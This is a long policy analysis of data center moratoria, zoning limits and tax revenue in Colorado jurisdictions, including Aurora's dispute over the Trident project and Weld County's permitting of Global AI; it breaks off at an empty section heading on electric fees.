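Larimer County is further along than Denver, although no one has applied to build a data center on the land it zones. It has extended its original 30-day pause twice, for a total of almost 13 months. In late October it published draft rules that would ban data centers of 30 MW or more, according to The NoCo Herald's *Larimer County draft rules would ban data centers of 30 megawatts* (2026). Smaller ones would have to be at least 1,000 feet from places such as homes, schools and parks. Flexential's Parker building, at about 29 MW, would be just under the limit.

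The draft also bans evaporative cooling, which removes heat by evaporating water, and requires at least 80% renewable energy. According to Larimer County's *Data Center Regulations*, the county chose 30 MW to match the failed state bill and decided against a complete ban because small data centers support services such as emergency dispatch and cellular networks. The page wrongly describes a higher "Water Use Efficiency", the ratio of water used to power consumed, as more efficient, when a higher ratio means more water for the same power. The county needs to correct this before the rules, which require a ratio of 0.8, become final.

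In a county survey, 94% of 6,677 respondents said they would not support a data center in Larimer County, and 2% said they would. People chose whether to take the survey, so it probably drew those most strongly opposed. A national Gallup poll that Westword cites may be a better guide to opinion. It found that about 70% opposed data center construction in their own town.

Larimer County's planning commission has a hearing on 16 December, and the county commissioners have theirs on 11 January, about six weeks before the moratorium ends. If they vote on schedule, the county will have rules in place by the time it ends.

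Jefferson County's commissioners approved a moratorium the day after Denver's vote, and it runs through March 2027. It covers new applications and rezonings but exempts land already zoned specifically for data centers, according to Denver7's *Jefferson County imposes temporary moratorium on development of new data centers*. Since zoning alone creates no vested right, this exemption may be more generous than the law requires. Commissioner Rachel Zenzinger wanted time to study the water supply and data centers' effects on areas where houses meet wildland. Denver7 describes the vote as a new moratorium, while Westword calls it an extension.

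Broomfield paused only data centers of 10 MW or more, but its pause lasts 18 months, until about January 2028. Longmont's council chose a size limit instead of a pause. To keep out hyperscale projects, in June it capped data centers at 5% of the region's grid, or 100 MW, which would still allow for CoreSite's entire Denver campus.

More towns and cities adopted moratoria in the fall. Berthoud's trustees voted 5–2 on 22 September for a year-long pause, as Heltzell (2026) reported in *Berthoud OKs 1-year pause on data-center applications*. Loveland's 12-month pause began in October. City staff told planning commissioners they were concerned about noise, heat and how close data centers might be to homes and schools. They had not drafted any rules by mid-October but hoped to have them ready by early summer, before the pause ends. Aurora passed a moratorium on 23 November after months of refusing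 to.

| Government | Length of pause | What it covers | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | One year, to 21 May 2027 | Applications with a data center as the primary use | No specific rules for data centers | The Gazette |
| Larimer County | Almost 13 months, to 25 February 2027 | Large-scale data processing on unincorporated land | No definition in the code; water, power and nuisances | Larimer County |
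| Jefferson County | Through March 2027 | New applications and rezonings, except on land zoned for data centers | Water, wildfire areas and an old definition | Denver7; Westword |
| Broomfield | 18 months from July 2026 | Data centers of 10 MW or more | Time to study and write rules | Westword |
| Lochbuie | Five years from July 2026 | New data centers | Time for residents to be heard | Westword |
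| Loveland | 12 months from October 2026 | Data centers | Code predates large data centers | The NoCo Herald |
| Phillips County | Six months, to 27 August 2026 unless extended | Any building designed for networked computers | Existing rules do not address the impacts | Phillips County |

Support for pausing extends well beyond Denver and its liberal suburbs. Woodland Park and Monument, which both passed moratoria, are in conservative counties, according to Westword. Rio Blanco County, in the rural northwest, approved one in July, as Henderson (2026) reported in *Commissioners approve data center moratorium*. Adding the Rio Blanco and Phillips county moratoria and the earlier ones in Logan and Boulder counties raises the statewide total from at least 20 jurisdictions to at least 24.

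### The objections and the replies

Business groups say a moratorium drives investment away. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said it signals to companies that a place is "closed for business." Daniel Riley of the Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation called the worries about energy and water legitimate but told Denver's council that "a blanket moratorium on an entire industry is not the right tool." Union representatives were concerned about losing work. Julian Aguilar, of an electricians' local, said the CoreSite project could provide ten years of wages and benefits for the local's members. Much of that work would presumably be on the two buildings the council has now blocked.

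Paul Kashmann, another sponsor of the moratorium, replied that Denver was "no longer open for unregulated businesses" that threaten residents' health and welfare. Business opinion was less united than Diorio's statement suggests. The Downtown Denver Partnership, which represents downtown businesses, stayed neutral, and its vice president, Britt Diehl, called a pause before regulation "the reasonable approach."

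It is uncertain how much investment Colorado will lose. The largest developers tend to go where the subsidies are, according to Geller. Colorado lacks the big tax breaks, and 38 states offer some incentive for data centers, so many of the biggest projects would probably have gone elsewhere anyway. Smaller colocation companies, whose customers are often local, are more likely to move to a suburb than to leave the region. Denver loses tax revenue and jobs when they move, but the state loses much less. This reasoning gets weaker as more suburbs pass their own moratoria.

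Denver's decision is also less unusual than it was. The U.S. Data Center Moratorium Tracker listed 69 jurisdictions with active moratoria in May, according to The Gazette. In October, KGTV reported that nearly 500 communities had a moratorium or ban. The two counts may use different definitions, but a company that refused to deal with any place that had paused would have far fewer places left to build.

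Diorio proposed that local governments work with the industry on reasonable rules instead of pausing. They could do both, and the industry has a seat on Denver's working group. But if a government keeps accepting applications while it writes the rules, projects filed in the meantime would be exempt from them. This is the best reason to pause first, at least where developers are likely to apply, and Diorio's statement doesn't address it. In a place like Larimer County, which has no applications, the pause does little harm but has also held back no known project.

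Critics on both sides doubt that a pause will lead to a decision. State Representative Kyle Brown, who respects the local moratoria but wants statewide rules, noted that they end and asked, "and then what do we do afterward?" Denver council member Flor Alvidrez voted for the moratorium but said the administration's task forces had never worked out. The Globeville Elyria-Swansea Coalition warned that the year "must not become a lobbyist waiting room," according to Mile High CRE's *City Council Enacts Moratorium on Data Center Development*. Supporters of the moratorium similarly asked the council for an enforceable ordinance within the year in a form letter, Action Network's *Ensure the Data Center Moratorium Protects the People*.

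So far, Colorado's data center moratoria have a fairly good record of producing rules. Logan County replaced its 180-day moratorium with regulations after 119 days, and Boulder County adopted its 50-kilowatt limit about three weeks before its six-month moratorium was due to expire. But a short pause can turn into a long one. In February 2012, Boulder County's commissioners stopped accepting oil and gas applications for six months while they updated their rules. They extended that moratorium repeatedly, even after finishing the update, according to the State of Colorado's *State motion for summary judgment* (2017), filed in its lawsuit against the county.

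Johnston has said that when Denver's one-year moratorium ends, the city could extend it, dramatically restrict new data centers or stop allowing them. CoreSite has two buildings planned and doesn't know when it can apply for them with confidence. That uncertainty may be worse for the company than a strict rule, which it could at least design the buildings to meet.

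## How Aurora went from rejecting a moratorium to passing one

On 10 August, Aurora's city council considered two resolutions that both called for new data center rules. Members disagreed over whether to keep accepting applications while city staff wrote the rules. The council first rejected a moratorium, but had passed one by late November after a fight over a project called Trident, which few people had mentioned in August.

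### The two resolutions of 10 August

Council member Curtis Gardner proposed new data center standards without a moratorium. His resolution would ban evaporative cooling and require setbacks (minimum distances from neighboring property) and planted buffers in places such as mixed-use districts. The city manager could recommend other standards and had 35 days to report back. Sentinel Colorado reported that the standards would apply only to future projects. The five data centers already in the development process in June would be exempt.

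Amy Wiles wanted a pause on new applications and a longer list of restrictions. Her resolution would have limited where companies could build and required special or conditional use permits, setbacks and buffers. The Sentinel reported that it would also have banned closed-loop cooling, but this is almost certainly a mistake for evaporative cooling, since closed-loop systems save water.

News outlets disagree about how long her pause would have lasted. Denver7 reported six months, as did The Center Square's *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers*, in very similar wording. The Sentinel reported that the pause was indefinite and that the council had removed a separate plan for a six-month moratorium from the agenda at the start of the meeting. The Sentinel is more likely to be right because its report accounts for both proposals. Residents who spoke that night praised the six-month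 plan, which may have led the other outlets to confuse the two.

The Sentinel named the members who opposed each resolution. The table fills in the rest by elimination, including both of Gianina Horton's votes.

| Members | Wiles's pause (failed 5–6) | Gardner's standards (passed 7–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Alison Coombs, Alli Jackson, Ruben Medina, Amy Wiles | For | Against |
| Gianina Horton | For | For |
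| Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Curtis Gardner, Stephanie Hancock, Angela Lawson, Mayor Mike Coffman | Against | For |

Gardner said his approach balanced residents' concerns against letting businesses operate. The case for skipping a pause was stronger in Aurora than in Denver because Aurora's code already regulated data centers. It allowed them only on industrial land, in airport districts, in mixed-use office-industrial areas and, after public hearings and a final council decision, in some other mixed-use districts. Aurora also had a guide for large water users, and data centers had to meet the same noise limits as other businesses.

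Some members who voted against the pause said they did not want to drive business away. They pointed to the money data centers bring the city, which City Manager Jason Batchelor put at more than $24 million. That figure is a weak argument against the pause, which would have covered only new applications and left the nine existing data centers open and paying taxes. The members' real worry was future investment, which nobody at the meeting seems to have estimated.

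Wiles called her resolution "pro-community" rather than anti-business. She said she wanted "to get things right before we get too far down the road." Most residents who spoke agreed with her. They worried about water, electricity and the effects on nearby homes, and wanted stricter zoning.

Coffman, who broke the tie, said he chose the narrower resolution because it had a timeline of about 30 days. If the city could have new rules by mid-September, a pause would have added little, since few developers could prepare and file an application in that time. But in December the council was still working on a basic rule about distance from homes.

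### The Trident proposal

Trident was a plan by Vantage Data Centers, a developer that leases space wholesale to large customers. Vantage planned two two-story buildings, totaling about 860,000 square feet, on 108 acres at 23001 East 48th Avenue in northeast Aurora, according to Baxtel's *Vantage*, an industry directory page. The first building was planned for 2028. The site is in Windler, a planned community, near Green Valley Ranch, a large residential area.

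The project would have had about three and a half times the floor area of Flexential's building in Parker, and over 40% more than CoreSite's whole campus in Denver. If it had used as much power per square foot as those two, it would have drawn roughly 90 to 110 MW. The figure could have been much higher, because buildings designed for AI often use more power per square foot.

Trident is separate from the campus that QTS is already building on 80 acres on the city's eastern edge. The QTS campus has a planned capacity of more than 177 MW and will be one of Xcel's biggest customers, according to The Center Square. Baxtel places it 3.7 miles from the Trident site. Trident did not yet have the city's approval, so its opponents had a chance to block it that neighbors of the QTS campus no longer had.

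In late September, residents near the proposed Trident data center took their complaints to the council. One told members that they too would retire one day, and added, "I certainly hope you're not betrayed by developers and government officials," according to Harford (2026), in *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents*. People who had bought homes in a new neighborhood had not expected a data center next to it.

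The council's August decision did not help these residents. Gardner's standards exempted projects already in the development process, and Wiles's pause would have applied only to new applications. If Vantage had filed its site plan by August, Trident could have gone ahead under either resolution.

### Coffman's change of course

On 5 October, Coffman announced that he wanted to stop Trident "regardless of the litigation risk that the city may face," as Harford (2026) reported in *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project*. Eight weeks earlier, he had cast the deciding vote against a much milder measure. Harford attributes the change to the public backlash.

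Aurora faced considerable legal risk. Vantage's site plan was still under city review in October, so the company did not yet have a vested right. But it could have argued that Aurora had to decide on Trident under the code in force when it applied, regardless of what the council passed later. Vantage could also afford a lawsuit. According to Baxtel, it had secured $2 billion in September for early-stage projects in North America.

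By October, a pause on new applications was routine, since hundreds of American communities had done something similar. Halting Trident carried a different risk because it would have singled out a company that had already spent money on a plan for a particular site. Council members could reasonably support the pause and oppose the halt, but a pause that didn't apply to Trident did little for residents who wanted the project gone.

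Sentinel Colorado's editorial *Only facts and details can solve Aurora's data center dilemma* (2026) called for "vetted, site-specific evidence" to separate real hazards from speculation. This was sensible advice for judging Trident, and such evidence would also have helped the city in court. It was less relevant to the pause, which would have given the city time to collect the evidence.

The same day, 15 October, Coffman called a special meeting to reconsider a moratorium, and Wiles again proposed halting development while the city wrote its rules (Harford, 2026, *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium*). Four days later Coffman canceled the meeting. He said some members would not support an indefinite moratorium, and it was unlikely to pass without their votes (Harford, 2026, *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium,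 citing votes*).

Mayor Coffman's support was not enough to pass the new version, which is surprising because he had cast the deciding vote against the pause in August. If the other ten members had held their positions, his switch would have turned a 6–5 defeat into a 6–5 victory. One of the August supporters may have had doubts about the new version, or the measure may have needed more than a simple majority, as emergency ordinances often do in Colorado cities. Absences could also have affected the result.

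### Vantage's request and the vote of 26 October

Vantage then asked the city to delay both the moratorium and the new regulations while the company looked for another site, as Harford (2026) reported on 22 October in *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium*.

The request makes sense because moving a project to a new site requires a new application, which Aurora could not have accepted during a moratorium. Vantage's existing application might well have survived, so a moratorium could have left the company with only one place in Aurora to build, the site that neighbors most objected to. New regulations posed a similar problem, since they would have applied to the new site but perhaps not to the old one.

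Residents still had good reason to be suspicious, because Vantage was asking the city to give up its leverage in return for a search that might find nothing. If the city agreed and the search failed, the company could return to East 48th Avenue with its application intact. One official, apparently Coffman, refused to support any delay and said the city needed rules to ensure "that we never have another Trident situation again."

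On 26 October the council rejected the moratorium. Harford reported that residents shouted "shame" and that Gary Zimmerman's neighbors cheered as he told the members, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us." Vantage's request may have made it easier to vote no, because it suggested that Trident could leave without the city forcing it to.

That hope soon looked weaker when Mark Freeman, apparently speaking for Vantage, said, "No decision has been made to relocate the project" (Harford (2026), *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs*, published on 6 November). His statement was consistent with the company's earlier one, since a developer can look for a site without committing to move, but it confirmed that the neighbors had no firm promise of relocation.

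Coffman tried again and failed again, as Harford reported on 10 November.

### The moratorium of 23 November

Later that month, another moratorium proposal went to the council together with a rule on relocating Trident, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026). Pairing the two addressed the problem Vantage had raised in October, which was that a moratorium alone would make it harder for the company to leave the site.

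The council passed the moratorium on 23 November. "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed," Coffman said, according to Harford.

His remark fits Trident better than the moratorium, which might not have stopped a project already under review. By then, Vantage had given up the site or was about to. The Denver Focal's *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026) reported the withdrawal the next day, citing the television station 9News. Harford (2026), in *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations*, attributes the withdrawal to community concerns about the nearby neighborhoods.

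The residents therefore got what they wanted most without the city having to refuse Vantage's application and defend that refusal in court. Their pressure on the company seems to have mattered at least as much as their pressure on the council, which had repeatedly turned them down. But the threat of a moratorium probably helped, because each new attempt by Coffman gave Vantage another reason to doubt that it could build on schedule.

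Of the six who voted no in August, Coffman most clearly changed his mind. His support had not been enough in October or early November, so at least one other member probably switched too. Two changes could have persuaded reluctant members. First, the October proposal was indefinite, while the one that passed lasts about ten months, through September 2027. A fixed term of less than a year is easier to defend in court than an open-ended one. Second, Vantage was leaving, and if members knew that before the vote, they could support a pause with much less fear of a lawsuit over Trident.

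### The proposed ban on tax breaks

Some in Aurora also wanted to stop the city from giving data centers tax incentives, the opposite of Douglas County's approach. The council advanced a ban on these incentives in early November, when it rejected the moratorium. No news outlet appears to have reported a final vote on the ban by early December.

Coombs, who had supported the pause in August, pointed out that the council already had "the ability to vote on every sales and use tax incentive," Harford reported. By this reasoning, the ban is unnecessary because members can vote against any incentive they dislike. The ban would indeed give the council no new power, and a later council could repeal an ordinary ban by majority vote.

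A ban could still matter before a proposal reaches the council, because city staff could not offer an incentive during negotiations and a developer would know not to budget for one. Repealing a ban to help one company would also attract far more attention than approving a single agreement. Douglas County's commissioners first listed the Flexential rebate among routine items, which they could not have done if they had needed to lift a ban first.

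The incentives Coombs mentioned involve sales and use taxes, which apply when a company buys equipment. Use tax covers purchases made elsewhere for use in the city. Douglas County's rebate covers the yearly equipment tax, so an Aurora ban that covered only sales and use taxes would still allow a rebate like Flexential's.

### Microsoft's application and the draft buffer

The dispute in northeast Aurora continued after Trident withdrew. Microsoft has proposed a data center near 56th Avenue and the E-470 toll road, eight avenues north of the Trident site. The city began reviewing the application hours before the council passed the moratorium, according to The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026). Harford confirmed on 1 December that the project is going ahead despite the moratorium.

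The Denver Focal gave the size as 385,000 square feet in that article and as 1.5 million square feet eight days later. Both figures may be correct if the smaller one is for a single building, since four buildings of that size would total 1.54 million square feet. In that case, the full project would be much larger than Trident.

Microsoft's timing is the best argument for the pause that Wiles proposed in August. Unless the company had already filed by then, an indefinite pause would have blocked its application until the city had new rules. Gardner's approach let developers keep applying for 15 weeks, and at least one very large project seems to have been filed in that time. Gardner could reply that Aurora already had zoning, noise and water rules, and that Microsoft must still pass the city's review.

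On 7 December, the council was due to consider a draft rule on how far data centers must be from homes. It would ban them on sites less than 750 feet from land zoned for homes and require conditional-use approval for sites between 750 feet and half a mile away, according to The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026). Larimer County's draft has a longer minimum distance, 1,000 feet, but Aurora's would affect more land because its conditional-use requirement would extend 1,890 feet beyond the area covered by the ban.

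The council would make the final decision in that wider strip, so neighbors of a future project like Trident could argue their case to elected officials before the city approved it. The rule may come too late for Microsoft's neighbors, because the company can argue that the old code governs an application the city was already reviewing.

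## Permanent limits and conditional approval: Boulder County, Colorado Springs, Logan and Weld

On 10 November, 13 days before Aurora passed a moratorium, Boulder County's commissioners voted unanimously to replace theirs with a permanent limit of 50 kilowatts, as VandenEinde (2026) reported in *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers*. Colorado Springs, Logan County and Weld County have also written lasting rules, but these allow much larger data centers if developers meet certain conditions.

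### What Boulder County still allows

The limit covers only the power the computers use, which the county calls "IT energy." It excludes cooling, so a data center at the limit would draw about 65 kilowatts in all if it were as efficient as Flexential's building in Parker, which has 450 times the capacity.

A conventional server rack draws roughly 5 to 10 kilowatts, so 50 kilowatts is enough for five to ten racks, about what a mid-sized company might keep in a server room. It isn't enough for modern AI equipment such as Nvidia's GB200 servers, which draw about 120 kilowatts per rack.

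Boulder County allows data centers under the limit only in its two industrial zoning districts, and each one must pass a Limited Impact Special Review, in which the county considers the project individually. Staff had proposed a limit of 75 kilowatts, but the commissioners lowered it to 50. The change will affect very few projects, since neither limit would allow even one of those AI racks.

The commissioners gave their reasons in June, when they paused applications for data centers and detention centers, neither of which the county's code defined. In Boulder County's *Data Centers and Detention Centers* (2026), Commissioner Claire Levy warned that the county could be "forced to allow these uses despite unacceptable impacts." Marta Loachamin was concerned about natural resources and the climate. Ashley Stolzmann said these facilities were affecting roads, noise, electricity, water and safety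 in other communities.

Levy's worry was realistic. One of the staff's drafts would have changed the definition of general industrial use to exclude larger data centers, which suggests that the old definition might have allowed them. But the county could have fixed that by defining data centers and setting almost any limit. Only the harms that Loachamin and Stolzmann described could justify such a low limit, and those come mainly from data centers hundreds of times larger.

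Larimer County's draft rules take a middle position. Below their 30 MW limit, they sort data centers into three tiers, according to The NoCo Herald: "micro or edge" centers under 1 MW, small ones from 1 to 10 MW and large ones from 10 to 30 MW. Boulder County's limit is 50 kilowatts, one-twentieth of the 1 MW ceiling on Larimer's smallest tier. The small data centers that Larimer wants to keep for emergency dispatch and cellular networks would have to fit within that limit in Boulder County or go in a city.

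The county can reasonably answer that cities, where its limit doesn't apply, are a better place for data centers. But Longmont has its own cap, which the council voted 6–1 to set at 5% of the region's grid capacity or 100 MW, whichever is lower, according to Denver7's *Longmont bans hyperscale data centers amid concerns about energy and water use*. The 100 MW limit applies only if the grid's capacity is at least 2,000 MW. Longmont's power supplier serves only four cities, so if "region" means that supplier's system, the cap is probably well below 100 MW.

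Boulder County's limit is also easy to enforce. A data center large enough to bother its neighbors would need a power connection far above 50 kilowatts, which would be hard to hide, and the county would not have to monitor noise or water use for decades. Unlike a moratorium, the limit has no expiration date, though the commissioners can change it later.

### Colorado Springs and Project Taurus

Raeden, a California company, wants to turn a former Intel chip plant in Colorado Springs into an AI data center of about 50 MW, 1,000 times Boulder County's limit. The building has about 451,000 square feet on 22 acres near Garden of the Gods Road. It already has a power allocation and fiber-optic connections, according to Bavto (2026), in *Five Colorado Cities and Counties Pause or Ban New Data Centers*.

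Published accounts disagree about when the city approved Project Taurus because three bodies were involved in the decision. The planning department approved a change to the site's development plan on 11 June, and residents within three miles had until 22 June to appeal. In July the planning commission voted 6–2 to reject an appeal, according to Pikes Peak Bulletin's *CO Springs Planning Commissioners reject activists' attempt to stop data center*. The city council, the only body that could still overturn the approval, then scheduled the final hearing for 17 September. Axios was referring to the council's decision when it wrote in August that the city could approve its first data center the following month. The outcome of the hearing is unconfirmed.

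Taurus would almost certainly not be the city's first data center. Baxtel, the industry directory that published Bavto's article, tracks 13 sites in the Colorado Springs area, some of them already operating.

After the July hearing, Raeden co-founder Jason Green joked on talk radio that speakers had brought up Dr. Seuss and Greek mythology. He described the rest as "a consistent echo of the national drumbeat of concerns." His comments were dismissive, but general objections to data centers do carry little weight in an appeal like the opponents', where the main question is usually whether staff applied the existing code correctly.

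In August, about two months after staff approved Taurus, the city issued what Axios called guardrails, which require data center developers to cover infrastructure costs, conserve water and reduce noise. Under Colorado law, a project is generally subject to the rules in force when the developer applies, so Raeden might not have to follow the guardrails.

Raeden's plans would meet some of the city's aims. The company says its closed-loop cooling system will be filled once, with a few hundred thousand gallons, and then use no water day to day. But the city can hold Raeden to that only if it is in the approved plan or is a condition of approval.

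Unlike most local governments, Colorado Springs owns its electric utility. A county can ask a developer for a letter from a power company, but Colorado Springs Utilities controls its own rates and decides which large loads to serve. The city could probably use those powers to make Taurus pay for grid upgrades even if the guardrails didn't apply to it.

### Logan County's rules and the $15 billion proposal

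Logan County wrote its rules before any developer had applied. The regulations that replaced its moratorium in February cover data centers, battery storage and large-scale solar farms, as Allen Best wrote in Pagosa Daily Post's *BIG PIVOTS*. Regulating them together made sense because the project county officials expected would probably need all three.

That nearly 2-gigawatt project would replace winter wheat in an area with few paved roads. Best questioned whether it was fair to transform farmland so radically and compared the decision with Denver's over CoreSite. The two places are very different, but residents of both would live beside a large industrial project that mostly serves people elsewhere.

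The Logan County project's estimated value of up to $15 billion is about $7.5 million per megawatt. Flexential's building in Parker costs about $8.5 million per megawatt of computer capacity, excluding most of the computers. The Logan County estimate is therefore plausible for the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, but a project of that size filled with AI servers would cost far more.

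By February the county had rules but no application. A developer who applies now will know what the county requires, and will have a hard time arguing that officials changed the rules midway. Weld County was in a weaker position because the developer there had already bought a site.

### Weld County's zoning

Weld County has large oil and gas, farming and power industries. The county listed its priorities as "property rights, economic vitality, and responsible growth" when it explained its zoning update. The commissioners took up the data center rules in January, then postponed the final vote from February to 6 April for further study and public comment (Weld County, 2026).

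The code Weld County adopted in *Ordinance #2026-01* (2026) sets no limit on the size of a data center, and its definition of one includes the phrase "with no limitation on its peak electrical load." The code's 50 MW threshold applies only to the backup power system, but it could still hold back some larger projects. Developers usually want enough backup power to run the whole data center during an outage, so one planning a 100 MW facility might need separate permission for its generators.

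Developers must show that they have a water supply and provide a "will serve" letter from an electric utility. Data centers must meet a noise limit of 65 dB(C) at the property line in addition to the county's ordinary dB(A) limits. The C scale is better at picking up the hum of fans and cooling equipment because it counts most low-pitched sound, which the A scale discounts.

The county bans data centers on agricultural land. In the light industrial zone, a developer needs a special permit and public hearings before the planning commission and the county commissioners. In the other industrial zones, staff can approve a site plan, according to Yellow Scene (2026), so a data center much larger than Taurus could win approval there without a public hearing.

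Commissioner Scott James cast the only vote against the ordinance. He wanted it to require cooling systems that use little water, according to KUNC's *Weld County is embracing the AI data center boom* (2026). He did not oppose data centers, and told KUNC later that month that AI "truly is the future." Five months later, the board imposed the requirement he wanted on one project, making closed-loop cooling a condition of Global AI's permit.

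Weld appears never to have adopted a moratorium. *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust*, an August memo from the Federation of American Scientists, lists it among the counties that had one, perhaps because of the postponed vote. But that delay did not halt applications. In August, The Collegian, Colorado State University's student newspaper, asked why Weld had no moratorium. Planning manager Angela Snyder replied that the county "is very pro-business" and cited its power plants, landfills, and oil and gas companies.

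| | Boulder County | Colorado Springs | Weld County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | 50 kilowatts for the computers | None announced | None; backup power must be under 50 MW |
| Power | No new rule | Developer covers infrastructure costs | "Will serve" letter from the utility |
| Water | No new rule | Developer must conserve water | Proof of supply |
| Noise | No new rule | Developer must mitigate noise | 65 dB(C) at the property line, plus ordinary limits |
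| Distance from homes | No minimum listed; industrial districts only | None announced | No minimum listed; industrial zones only |
| Enforcement | County reviews each project first | City controls the electric utility | Permit holds and stop-work orders |
| Source | Boulder County | Axios; Bavto | Weld County; The Collegian |

The lack of a minimum distance matters most in Weld, where a data center can be any size. The drafts in Larimer County and Aurora include a minimum. Marc Savela, of the Broe Real Estate Group, told Weld's commissioners that the 600 acres immediately west of Global AI's site were zoned for 2,000 homes, Wilson reported. Under the county's code, the commissioners consider whether a data center is compatible with nearby development, including future development, but they have to decide what counts as compatible in each case.

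### Global AI and the stop-work orders

Global AI bought the former Carestream Health plant in late 2025, before Weld had any data center rules. The 438-acre property came with an approved site plan and building permits, and Snyder said an owner is "allowed to do a lot on a building you already have." Raeden had a similar head start at the Intel plant in Colorado Springs. In both places, a developer could make considerable progress under old industrial approvals before the public had a say.

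When Global AI requested permits for work specific to a data center, Weld put the requests on hold until the company complied with the new ordinance. The company went ahead with some of the work anyway, according to county documents that Colorado Public Radio obtained, and the county repeatedly issued stop-work orders. In early August, inspectors were preparing to check whether the company had corrected several building code violations, according to BizWest's *Weld cites GlobalAI for unpermitted work at data-center site* (2026).

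Inspectors identified four activities that went beyond Global AI's permits for building repairs. The company agreed to stop construction and correct the work rather than contest the findings, according to The Energy Mag's *Global AI Wins Colorado Data Center Permit Amid Power, Water Disputes*, summarizing Greeley Tribune reporting. Its attorney, David Foster, argued that the county had changed the rules after the company applied for permits and received some of them. He said the company had shown good faith by amending its application and going through the new review.

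Foster's argument has some merit, since a developer who has invested under one set of rules can reasonably object when they change, and Global AI might have taken the county to court. But it doesn't excuse work that went beyond the company's permits, or explain why the county had to order it to stop more than once. The dispute also illustrates the case for a moratorium while a county writes new rules. A moratorium in late 2025 could have kept the company from requesting more permits under the old code, though it would not have canceled those already issued.

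The hold on permits seems to have worked better than the stop-work orders. Without those permits, Global AI could repair the building but could not finish turning it into a data center, so it had to go through a public hearing. The county received more than 400 written comments, and the commissioners heard hours of testimony, mostly from opponents. Denver7's *Weld County commissioners approve proposed 41-acre data center* reports that when a company representative was asked whether the company had contacted people nearby, the representative said, "No, maybe that's a fault."

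But the violations appear to have had little effect on Global AI's plans. The commissioners approved its permit 5–0 on 9 September, about five weeks after BizWest reported the citation, and news reports of the vote mention no fine. Bonnie Jackson, a Weld County resident, had worried the company might be "let off with a fine that they surely can pay." Michael Cadigan, Global AI's chief operating officer, said the first data hall could be running by the end of the year.

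Some commissioners questioned the company's record but found that the application met the county's rules. They may have had little choice, because officials normally judge a land-use application by the criteria in the code, which usually don't include a developer's past conduct. Weld could have used that record to write stricter conditions, such as independent inspections at the company's expense. The reported conditions cover cooling, noise and the cost of eventually closing the site, but include no such inspections or similar safeguards.

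Global AI met Weld County's electricity requirement with a will-serve letter from the Poudre Valley Rural Electric Association, but the letter did not settle whether the company had a secure power supply. Hugh Gottschalk, an attorney for Windsor Renewal, objected that it allocated no specific amount of power, lasted only three years and did not explain how the power would reach the site. Commissioners Kevin Ross and Jason Maxey also asked how the company could meet the county's requirements without secure electricity. Foster replied that the code required a letter and the company had one. He was right about the code, so Weld has good reason to specify what future letters must contain.

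The closed-loop cooling requirement should be the easiest permit condition to enforce, because inspectors can check the equipment before the data center opens. The noise conditions will be harder to enforce, and the county will have to keep measuring for as long as the data center runs. Foster said the site would operate at around 65 decibels except in emergencies, the same number as the county's limit. If he meant 65 dB(A) at the property line, the C-scale reading would probably be higher and would break the limit. The permit also holds the company to the existing background noise around the site, which may be lower than the county's limit.

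The commissioners also required a bond to pay for decommissioning, the work of clearing out the site if the data center closes. They voted before the exact wording was final. Their discussions focused on returning the building to its current condition while keeping any improvements a future tenant could use. The permit covers only about 41 acres, so a large expansion across the rest of the property would presumably need another review.

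The county could eventually lose control of the whole site because of its water supply. Greeley supplies the property with water under an old contract that ends in March 2027. Greeley and neighboring Windsor have each offered to supply it after that, but only if they can annex it. The day before the county's vote, Greeley's council approved a preliminary agreement to annex the site by the end of March 2028. Greeley must first annex an adjacent industrial park, and Windsor is challenging that annexation.

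If Greeley succeeds in annexing the site, the city will take over its zoning. The county's noise limits and cooling requirement would then apply only if Greeley adopted them or wrote them into its agreement with Global AI. The city will have the most leverage before it commits to supplying the water.

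## What communities gain in revenue and jobs

Greeley and Windsor are both trying to annex Global AI's site in Weld County, presumably because each expects the data center to bring in more than it costs. A community's gain depends on which taxes and fees it can collect, and on whether the data center would have come without a tax break. Oklahoma State University Extension, which advises communities on data centers, says revenue varies heavily with local tax structures and negotiated agreements. Parker is a useful example because the tax rates are public and Flexential's building there is nearly finished.

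### Parker's account

The county's rebate estimate implies $110 million of equipment. That is more than the ten largest equipment accounts in Parker combined, which came to $90.5 million in 2025, according to Douglas County. Yet the town would collect little from it because Parker's property tax levy is less than a seventh of the county's.

The taxable value of the land and building is harder to estimate. PCL's construction price of $192 million includes power and cooling equipment, some of which is probably taxed as equipment. The table assumes a round $100 million for the land and building, and applies the 2025 levies and a 25% assessment rate to the building and the equipment.

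| Yearly revenue | Town of Parker | Douglas County | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on land and building, if worth $100 million | $65,000 | $494,000 | $1.14 million |
| Equipment tax, if equipment averages $110 million | $71,000 | None after the rebate | $1.25 million |
| Fee on electric bills, as the developer forecast | $1.5–1.7 million | None | None |
| Total | $1.6–1.8 million | $494,000 | $2.4 million |

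The table leaves out sales and use tax because companies pay it only when they buy something. Parker's rate is 3%, so each $10 million of taxable equipment would bring the town $300,000. If Flexential and its tenants eventually install $233 million of equipment, roughly what the county's estimate implies, the town would collect about $7 million. It would take the town about 98 years to collect as much from its share of the equipment tax. The sales and use tax would arrive unevenly, as the building fills and companies replace old servers, and the town would collect less if it has agreed to waive any of the tax.

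Much of the schools' $2.4 million may not add to their budgets. Colorado sets most of each district's funding by formula, and the state pays what local property tax does not cover. When local revenue rises, the state's share generally falls, so taxpayers across Colorado would receive much of the benefit. Another 5.776 mills of the school levy go toward repaying the district's debts, and a larger tax base mainly allows the district to lower that rate for other taxpayers.

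Supporters can fairly point out that data centers cost little to serve. Each employs a few dozen people at most, who add few pupils to the schools and few cars to the roads. A housing development that paid the same taxes would need far more town, county and school services.

### The electric-fee forecast

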